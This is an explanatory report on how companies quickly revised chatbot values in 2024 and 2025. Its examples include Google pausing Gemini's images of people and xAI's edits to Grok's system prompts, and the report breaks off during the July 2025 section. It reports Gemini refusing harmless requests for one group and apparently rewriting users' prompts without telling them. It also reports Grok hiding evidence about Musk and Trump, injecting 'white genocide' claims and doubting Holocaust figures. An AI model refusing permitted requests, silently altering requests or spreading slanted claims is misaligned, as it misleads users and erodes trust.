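# Rapid public revisions of chatbot behavior after value controversies, 2024 to 2025

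## How a chatbot's values are set, and what lock-in means

In 2024 and 2025 several companies changed how their chatbots treat race, politics, honesty or censorship, in some cases within hours of a public outcry. Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from making images of people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rewrote the instructions of its chatbot Grok more than once. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The search company Perplexity retrained a copy of R1, a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions that the original avoided. These changes may suggest that the values of AI models stay easy to change, which would count against the worry that AI will lead to lock-in, a state in which some set of values persists for a very long time. They may also suggest that a few companies can quickly reset the values of chatbots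 that millions of people use. These interpretations could both be true, but they raise different worries, and how far each holds depends largely on which part of a chatbot a company changed and how deep the change went.

### The layers of a chatbot

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, makes the usual distinction between the model, which is the trained neural network, and the chatbot product, which combines the model with a system prompt, classifiers, filters and the software that delivers answers to users. A developer can set what the chatbot favors or refuses in any of these parts, but some take far more time and money to change than others.

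Pre-training is the slowest stage to redo. In this first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large collections of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed until someone trains the model again. If the text has a slant, the weights are likely to take on some of it. To change what the model learned at this stage, a developer has to assemble different text and repeat the run. For a leading model, this occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, which is too long for any company to do it in response to a week of bad press.

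Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. If someone asks a model fresh from pre-training for the capital of France, Timoneda explains, it is likely to continue with another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" Training on questions paired with good answers teaches it to reply "Paris", a fact it had already learned in pre-training. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning. One well-known case used around 13,000 pairs, and another used only 1,000. Next, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model to predict their rankings. The second model's scores then serve as a reward signal, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, the second model was trained on 33,000 prompts, and the number is probably much larger for current systems.

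Before raters can rank answers to a political question, someone has to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for this, and raters apply such rules along with their own judgment. Models also pick up some values that nobody chose. For example, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree with users. Changing values through post-training requires new examples or rankings, a modest amount of computing time compared with pre-training, and a round of tests before release. A company that already has the staff and systems could probably do this in days or weeks. If it has kept an earlier version, it can restore that version without retraining, which engineers call a rollback.

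The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before the user's message in every conversation. It can be a few lines or several pages long, and it can tell the model how to handle political questions. Someone can edit it in minutes, though any review the company requires adds time.

A chatbot also includes software outside the model. A classifier can block a request before the model receives it, and a filter can alter an answer before it reaches the user. When this software uses a list of forbidden words, an engineer can edit the list about as quickly as a system prompt. A new classifier takes longer because it needs its own training examples.

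Switching a feature off is the fastest but least precise remedy. A company can disable image generation, or take a whole chatbot offline, with almost no engineering work and without knowing what went wrong. The main drawback is that users lose the feature, including the many who had a harmless use for it.

### One question, followed through the layers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the stances of models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families at many points during post-training. Each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", five times each. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supporting, neutral toward or opposing the topic, and it agreed with human judgment 92 percent of the time in a sample of 100. The study defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each of the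 three stances across all questions on that topic, and a drift as the change in those averages between two points in training.

In the example that opens the paper, the pre-trained model's reply to the immigration question is neutral and the finished model's reply is supportive. Across all the immigration questions, the results depended heavily on the example answers used in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, nearly peaking after only 9 percent of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality changed by only 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the WildChat models' caution came from the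 older OpenAI model, which tended to give neutral, refusal-style replies. If so, a stance on immigration passed from one company's product into another model through a dataset, possibly without anyone choosing it.

The next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, changed the model's values less. Across three common methods, support for immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18. The researchers call such changes minimal, which seems a little strong for 0.18, since that exceeds the shift Alpaca produced. But their explanation is convincing. In the standard dataset they used, the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same political stance, so the training contains little information about which stance to favor. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in stance, the same methods could change the model's values.

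Now suppose that a company has released the model that supports immigration and wants it to stop taking sides. It could go back to post-training. It could also add one line to the system prompt, telling the model to lay out the main arguments on contested policies and to give no opinion of its own. The reason this can work is that a model computes its answer from two things, its weights and all the text in front of it. In the notation of the field,

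y ~ π_θ( · | s, x)

where y is the answer, θ the weights, s the system prompt and x the user's question. Post-training changes θ. The added line changes s, and with it the probability of every possible answer, while each number in θ stays exactly as it was. If the company deletes the line, the old answer comes back.

A system prompt can have a very large effect on a model's answers. Timoneda cites work by Bućan and colleagues, who gave political questionnaires to models and found that a persona written into the system prompt determined the answers, whichever model they used. But this kind of change does very little to some models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of each party's answers in the training data. They then tried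 to flip the models' answers with five interventions, three of which act only while the model is answering and do not change its weights.

One of these three interventions, called an override, flipped 58 percent of answers from Llama models that were neutral between the parties after each of their two training stages, but 2 percent from models that leaned Republican after each stage. One of the two interventions that do change the weights still flipped 20 percent of answers in the Republican-leaning group. These were small research models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial chatbots. The more important result is that how far an intervention can move a model's answers depends on what training has already put into the weights.

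The outer layers work differently because they need not change the model's answer. A classifier could catch the immigration question and return a stock refusal before the model receives it. To a user, that refusal looks much like one the model has learned. Urman and Makhortykh, in a study that Timoneda also cites, found that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. A user cannot tell from such a refusal whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter caused it.

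### Values and malleability

A chatbot's values are the stable patterns in what it favors, refuses, asserts or presents as good. This definition does not depend on whether a model holds values in any deeper sense, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute. Bhatia and colleagues go slightly further and treat a value as a hidden position that the model's stances reveal, but they measure the stances.

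A pattern in a chatbot's answers can be stable and still vary with the person asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six commercial systems, using scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, while Anthropic's Claude took one in 35 percent of its conversations with strongly conservative users and in almost none of the others. All six systems sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint about politics is a policy rather than an inability to take sides. In a public controversy, a screenshot of one bad answer is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot's values, because it may record a pattern, an accident, or the effect of one user's history with the chatbot.

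Malleability is how cheaply, quickly and thoroughly someone can change a chatbot's values. Adding a line to the system prompt is cheap and quick but not thorough, because the tendencies in the weights remain and can resurface in situations the instruction does not cover. Repeating pre-training on different text would be thorough but far too expensive for most purposes.

### Lock-in and ordinary persistence

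Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a careful definition of lock-in and argues that advanced AI could make extreme forms of it technically feasible. In an interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Finnveden summarized the idea as "predictable stability", meaning that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The probability is what a highly informed and reasonable observer would estimate, so a ruler's confidence that his order will last forever does not make it locked in.

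In the longer version, lock-in is an event that resolves much of the uncertainty about some important feature of the future, so that far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterward. Values are locked in when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was once possible, and none of them is likely ever to adopt values from outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors mean a condition that lasts at least millions of years.

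*Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) uses a narrower definition than Finnveden's. According to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, Riedel's definition requires a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Under this definition, values are locked in if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do essentially everything humans can do, forms a singleton and its values do not change over time. Riedel's definition thus specifies how lock-in happens, while Finnveden's leaves that open and also covers events with no ruling AI, such as human extinction.

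A third approach defines lock-in by whether change is still possible. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses the term when key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change, and the EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry describes values that "can no longer be altered". Finnveden avoids this wording because people might build AI systems that do not want certain changes, and the distinction between "cannot change" and "will not change" would then no longer be useful. His point also applies to chatbots, since a chatbot's values stay the same if the company could rewrite its system prompt in minutes but never wants to.

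None of these definitions covers ordinary persistence. A chatbot might lean toward one political party through four releases and two years. That bias would be persistent and perhaps hard to remove, but no well-informed observer would think it likely to survive a century of new models, owners and laws. Formation Research defines lock-in more loosely, as a situation in which a feature of the world is stable for a long time, and its examples include the Great Wall of China and the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini. Forethought uses Hitler's regime as an example of the opposite, since the planned Thousand-Year Reich fell after twelve years. Under the looser definition, a persistent bias in a popular chatbot might already qualify, which would make it rather uninteresting to ask whether AI leads to lock-in. No chatbot of 2024 or 2025 comes close to meeting Finnveden's definition. The episodes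 can therefore bear on lock-in only indirectly, as evidence about whether AI systems are likely to stay easy to change.

### Five questions for every episode

The strength of that evidence depends on five things about each episode: which layer the company changed, how fast it acted, who made the decision, who noticed the problem, and what stayed the same.

The layer matters because fixing a system prompt is poor evidence that the weights are easy to change. It is also the hardest of the five to establish, because developers disclose only part of how they shape their chatbots and, as Timoneda points out, an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behavior. Often the company's own account is the only evidence. Speed depends on whether it is measured from the fault or from the first headline, since a fix that came a day after the headline may have come months after the fault.

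Who decided (an executive, a team following a procedure, or an employee acting alone) bears directly on the worry that a few companies hold too much control. Who noticed is relevant to both lessons. If a company acts only after an outcry, it corrects the values that users can see and object to, and a slant too subtle to show in a screenshot may last much longer. What stayed the same gets the least attention because companies seldom announce it. For example, a company can remove a chatbot's image generator overnight without changing any of the underlying model's weights.

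## Google pauses Gemini's images of people, 2024

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, about three weeks after the feature launched. It acted within days of the first widespread complaints, but took about six months to offer a replacement.

### From launch to pause

In early 2024, Gemini used a separate model, Imagen 2, to generate pictures from users' requests. The trouble began when a former Google employee asked for pictures of a Swedish woman and an American woman, among others, and the results seemed to show mostly or only women of color. He posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". According to Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, right-wing accounts took up the complaint and began asking for historical figures such as the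 Founding Fathers, with similar results.

Journalists could reproduce much of this. A colleague of Robertson's asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got results that seemed to include Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922.

Gemini also refused some requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* gives the example of a request for a "glamour shot" of a couple, which Gemini fulfilled for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but refused for a white couple. When Fox Business reporters asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini replied that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race", according to *Google admits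 its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

On Wednesday, February 21, Google apologized on X for inaccuracies in historical images and promised to improve them immediately. In Robertson's tests that day, Gemini drew the Founding Fathers as almost entirely white. On a desktop computer, it refused to draw German soldiers of the Nazi period or an American president from the 1800s, but the mobile app still produced the diverse German soldiers. Google's engineers may have been blocking requests one at a time and been unable to keep up. On Thursday morning, the company paused all images of people.

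On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He named two faults. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as those set in a particular historical period. This accounts for the diverse German soldiers. Second, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which accounts for the refusals.

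The second part of this explanation is incomplete, because a model with fixed weights cannot grow more cautious by itself. Raghavan did not specify whether the change came from successive rounds of tuning before the launch or from something Google changed afterward. General caution also doesn't explain why Gemini would draw a Chinese couple but not a white one. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group, but he did not explain why it refused one group more than others.

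### The bias Google wanted to correct

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures and tend to reproduce the stereotypes in them. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced figures who were all white and almost all male, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of color. Raghavan argued for correcting this because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for pictures of football players or a person walking a dog may not want everyone in them to have the same ethnicity.

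OpenAI had faced the problem two years earlier. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) recounts that users of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 noticed in April 2022 that its images of "CEOs" usually showed white men. In July OpenAI began inserting words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into users' requests without showing them the change.

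*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) examined a later version of this technique in DALL-E 3, in which a language model expands the user's short request into a detailed description and the image model works from that description. Including the words "a group of" in a request seemed to trigger a mention of diversity. The request "a group of rich people" produced a description that began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some range of skin tones. The request "rich people" typically produced a description that did not mention diversity, and the images generally lacked it.

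The most useful test used the phrase "a successful person". All 20 images showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, yet none of the 20 descriptions mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The stereotype therefore came from the image model. Rewriting a request can counteract such a default, but the default returns whenever the system fails to rewrite the request.

### Did Gemini rewrite its users' requests?

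Many outsiders concluded that Gemini used the same technique. Ars Technica reported that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a request before passing it to the image model. Part of the evidence was a user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe the system, which is weak evidence because chatbots often invent details about how they work.

A screenshot that Know Your Meme reproduces is better evidence. In it, a user asks for an image of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declines and offers a written description that would include the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned neither. If the screenshot is genuine, the most likely explanation is that something added those words to the request before Gemini replied.

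The technology newsletter Platformer treated it as established that Gemini rewrote users' requests. Its *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also includes a notice for a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, partly about why Gemini rewrites prompts, so Google may have been more open about this in conversation than in writing. On this point, Raghavan's statement mentions only "tuning", which could mean further training of a model or a change to its written instructions. He acknowledged the aim and the two faults but neither confirmed nor denied that Gemini rewrote requests.

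Press accounts did not settle which part of the system was at fault either. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, blamed both errors in fine-tuning and the "software guardrails" on top of the model. These are different causes, since only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Hidden rewriting of prompts probably explains most of the historical images, but the source of the refusals remains unclear.

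### A six-month repair

On February 26, four days after the pause, Hassabis told a conference in Barcelona that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly" and that Google hoped to have it back in "the next couple of weeks, a few weeks", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). His estimate was reasonable if rewriting requests was the main cause. Ars Technica suggested that Google could change its instructions so that Gemini added no diversity to requests about historical subjects.

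Making such an instruction work is harder than it sounds. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. They used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to label the races or genders in each group, and two people who checked a sample judged about 93 percent of the labels correct. They then asked the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the groups with and without an instruction to show diverse people, and used software to classify the faces.

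Wan and colleagues measured racial accuracy as the share of seven racial categories that an image correctly includes or leaves out. DALL-E 3 scored 65 percent without the diversity instruction and 57 percent with it. Even without the instruction, the average image showed about 1.3 racial groups too many, possibly because DALL-E 3 adds diversity of its own. The instruction raised this excess to about 2. When a language model first looked up the relevant history on Wikipedia and added it to the request, both measures became better than they were without the instruction, but many images were still wrong. Accuracy rose to 69 percent and the excess fell to about 1. The researchers could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its images of people.

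Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. Google co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). In a memo to employees on February 27, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

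The feature came back much later than Hassabis had suggested. On August 28, Google announced that Gemini would again make images of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3 (9to5Google, 2024). At first, only subscribers to the paid Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions would get the feature, and only in English. Google promised in *New in Gemini* to extend it to more users and languages "soon", but gave no date. It still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google credited the return to technical improvements, better test sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles", but did not explain what had been wrong with the old version.

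The repair itself therefore took at most six months. Google may have fixed the original fault much earlier and held the feature back until Imagen 3 was ready, or until another embarrassment seemed unlikely. Even so, restoring the images took much longer than stopping them. Google could stop them by blocking a category of requests, but to bring them back it had to decide when a range of people is appropriate, build a system that could tell those cases apart, and test it well enough to risk a second launch.

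Google kept Gemini's text chatbot online while repairing it. Users had found that the chatbot would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's posting of memes had done more harm. Pichai's memo covered both text and images, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and reported substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts. In a letter that the Office of Senator Lummis (2024) released in June, Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance complained that Google had still made no public statement about the written answers and had named no concrete steps to correct them. Outsiders could see when Google stopped and restarted Gemini's images of people, but they had little way to tell when or how much it had changed the written answers.

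In 2026 the Gemini app makes and edits pictures of people as an ordinary feature, and Google's *Tips for getting the best image generation and editing* advises on keeping a person's likeness consistent across several images. Google also documents automatic rewriting of requests in a separate service for software developers. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the service adds detail by default to requests sent to several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Developers can turn this off, and they can see the rewritten text if their original request was under 30 words. These documents don't show how the app now responds to a request for the Founding Fathers or a white couple.

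### Ideology and retreat

Many conservatives saw the images as an attempt to impose an ideology. In their letter, the senators asked whether Google would commit to "prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" when it trained future models. The refusals support this criticism better than the historical errors do, because a system that adds diversity to every request will produce a Black Founding Father without anyone intending it. A system applies different standards to different groups if it draws couples of several ethnicities but refuses to draw a white one and then lectures the user about stereotypes. If Gemini also rewrote requests without telling users, most of them could not have known that someone had made this choice for them.

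Albergotti argued that the affair was not really about bias because, as far as he understood, nobody at Google had meant Gemini to depict the Pope as a woman or Vikings as Black. He is probably right about the intention. But either nobody at Google asked Gemini for a picture of a white couple before the launch, or someone did and the company released the feature anyway. Brin's remark about testing suggests the first, which would still mean that Google's staff had looked much harder for one kind of bias than for the other.

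The opposite complaint is that Google gave up a legitimate aim under political pressure. Platformer defended the aim on the grounds that a chatbot usually does not know who is using it or whom they expect to see, so showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one of the pictures will suit the user. Robertson added that an all-white set of German soldiers from 1943 makes historical sense, while "an American woman" has no single accurate portrait. Google did face political pressure. House Republicans shared a New York Post cover about the images with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

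This criticism of the pause is not very persuasive, since the historical pictures were wrong whoever complained about them. Google also kept defending its aim of showing a range of people that week. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google would "continue to do this for open ended prompts", such as a person walking a dog. The criticism has more force against the relaunch. In its August announcement, Google emphasized the user's control over the picture and did not repeat that commitment. It may have kept the aim and stopped advertising it. Generating a few dozen images of "a successful person" would have been a simple way to check, but Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024, when Gemini was not drawing people.

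## Grok instructions blamed on employees, February and May 2025

In February 2025, Grok's answers about misinformation caused an outcry. Users could read the instruction responsible, whereas outsiders could only infer what Google had told Gemini to do. xAI removed the instruction the same weekend. In May, another change to Grok's instructions made it bring up South African racial politics in conversations about baseball and television. xAI blamed both incidents on edits that nobody in charge had approved.

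### February: a line about Musk and Trump

xAI had released Grok 3, its most advanced model at the time, only a week earlier. Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking", but some of its first answers were awkward for him. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Donald Trump, and in some versions Musk. As The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) recounts, xAI added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. The company was already using the system prompt for quick repairs.

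Over the weekend of February 22, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network, with the "Think" setting on, which displays the reasoning the model writes before it answers. That reasoning referred to an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user posting as Wyatt Walls traced the line to the part of the prompt that handles search results, according to MacRumors (2025). AINews' *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change* relays that a TechCrunch reporter reproduced the behavior once, but that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning.

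The instruction told Grok to disregard the evidence against the two men, not to defend them, and Grok named other public figures instead. Someone who asked the same question without the "Think" setting would have seen a normal answer with no sign that two names were missing.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. "Elon was not involved at any point", Babuschkin wrote, adding that the system was "working as it should" because xAI kept its prompts open for users to inspect.

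The quick reversal and the public admission fit this account, but only Babuschkin's word supports the claim that Musk had no part in the edit. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change the system prompt without review. A review seems to have existed and failed, since The Decoder reported that reviewers had missed the line before a larger update went out. The claim of openness was also weaker than it sounded, because the prompt told Grok never to display the prompt itself. Babuschkin said this was to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident.

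In April, after the line was removed, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, even after rephrased and follow-up questions. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for more openness about other ways of steering Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected an intentional change, perhaps further training, but a few conversations are not enough to tell a deliberate change from a side effect of a routine update.

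### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

Anyone on X can tag Grok in a thread and get a public reply, and many users had begun asking it to settle arguments. In the second week of May, the Trump administration brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. Trump and Musk had claimed that white South Africans faced genocide, which the South African government denies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organized killings of white farmers.

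xAI later said that someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. For several hours that day, the bot brought up South Africa whatever users asked. When a baseball podcast asked for shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then discussed attacks on white farmers and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title uses a word for a white farmer. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* lists other questions that drew similar replies, including ones about HBO Max's new name and cuts to Medicaid. When some users told Grok that it was off topic, it apologized and then returned to South Africa.

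Many of these replies did not endorse the claim. When a user asked about a pitcher's salary, Grok called the claim "highly debated", cited figures from AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, and added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". In other posts, preserved in the AI Incident Database, Grok wrote that it had been "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and that the instruction conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers. If Grok did receive this instruction, it changed what Grok talked about much more than what Grok asserted. This would fit the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which an instruction could only partly override what a model had learned in training.

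The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, blaming "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and values. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, let the public comment on every change, and add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, since the person responsible had circumvented the existing process. It also said it was setting up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

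### How one line reaches every reply

Every request to Grok includes the same system prompt, s in the earlier notation, while the user's input, x, varies. An edit to s can therefore affect every reply, including replies about baseball.

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions where they apply, so a rule about contested policies hardly matters when someone asks about a shortstop. The May edit may have lacked wording that limited it to questions about South Africa, or it may have told Grok to raise the subject whatever the question. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, pointed out in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user.

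The way people use Grok on X may have made the problem worse. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok began its reply with "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial", according to Newsday (2025). The photo contained no obvious claim to check, so if the system prompt contained one about South Africa, Grok may have taken "this" to mean that claim.

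Golbeck concluded that someone had mistakenly made Grok give this answer in more cases than intended. If she is right, a more careful edit would have affected only questions about South Africa and been much harder for users to notice. The February line affected a similarly narrow set of questions, and users found it because a setting happened to display Grok's reasoning.

### Testing xAI's explanation for May

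Outside experts suspected a change to the system prompt before xAI confirmed one. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Golbeck suspected the prompt because Grok kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots normally vary their answers.

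Guzdial's first reason is weaker than it looks, because a model can fixate on a topic without being instructed to. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, in which it had amplified the parts of the model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Riedl mentioned amplification as a possible cause of Grok's behavior, along with a fault in fine-tuning that made the model apply a newly learned pattern too widely. The quick recovery doesn't rule out either cause, because a company can also quickly switch off an amplification or restore an earlier model.

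The prompt is still the most likely cause. Editing it takes far less work than the alternatives, the February incident had shown that a single line could get through, and xAI named the prompt and the time of the change. The reported examples also came from the bot on X, which has its own prompt. If someone had retrained the underlying model, the separate Grok assistant would probably have started talking about South Africa as well. Grok's own explanations are no better evidence than Gemini's were. It told one user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). After the company's statement it blamed a "rogue employee", which may have been a repetition of the news.

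It is much less clear who made the change. Newsday reported that an employee did, but xAI only implied this by promising to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The company did not name anyone or publish the altered text. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI also did not explain how an unauthorized person had such access or why nobody noticed at first.

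In *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Gizmodo suspected Musk himself. The day before the incident, Musk had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The original poster said each cross represented a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of any race. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof of Musk's involvement and that employees might have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favor. The timing gives Musk or a loyal employee a motive, but Musk had long made similar claims and South Africa was in the news that week. If Musk did order the edit, xAI's statement that it was unauthorized was false.

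If xAI's account is true, one employee was able to bypass its review process and change what a widely used chatbot said about a political subject to anyone who tagged it on X, without retraining the model. The edit was just as easy to make even if someone more senior ordered it. In February, Babuschkin had cited the users who caught the bad line as a sign that the system worked. In May, users again found the problem in public, after the altered prompt had shaped Grok's replies for hours.

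Guzdial warned against concluding that such edits give anyone precise control. He said it is hard to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, and that even correcting a single false belief can take a lot of time. The May incident supports him, since the edit exposed Grok to ridicule and many of its replies undercut the claim. The February line is a partial counterexample, because it took little effort, was fairly precise, and seems to have worked until users found it. But hiding two names from one kind of answer is a much smaller task than giving a chatbot a consistent ideology.

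### The first published prompts

xAI began publishing its prompts on May 15 in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history of changes. According to Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), the first release covered the Grok chat assistant, the search tool DeepSearch, a "Grok Explain" feature on X and the bot that replies to posts. Few large AI companies did this at the time. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found Anthropic to be one of the only others.

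Much of the text was mundane. The chat assistant's prompt identified xAI as Grok's developer and listed what Grok could do, such as analyzing X profiles and uploaded files. Some lines applied only when a particular feature was on. The instructions for replies on X had more to do with values. They included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." They also required Grok to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality, and not to treat search results as its own beliefs.

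On May 15, the day after the South Africa replies, Grok wrote that "mainstream sources" put the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures" because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. The Decoder suggested that this was a side effect of the unauthorized edit, which had reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. But xAI had restored the earlier prompt by then, and the version it published that day also told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream authority, so an instruction the company had approved may have contributed. By May 21, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

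Publication lets outsiders object to such a line before it causes harm, but only if the published text matches what Grok receives. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated the repository by hand, so a new instruction could take effect without appearing there. Willison also found that the published history lacked wording that xAI blamed for another failure that July. The repository was still public in August 2026.

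## Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction, July 2025

Less than two months after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, the bot on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Most early reports blamed an instruction that xAI had published a day or two before, but xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which its own software had accidentally added to the prompt. That same week, users found that the company's new model, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so.

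### From the announcement to the apology

Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers for weeks. When it stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

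Two new instructions then appeared in the published system prompt. NPR dates them to Sunday, July 6, but Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, dated them to Monday in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). One instruction told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The other told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The May prompt had already warned Grok against deferring to mainstream media, but Hansen considered the new wording more aggressive. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

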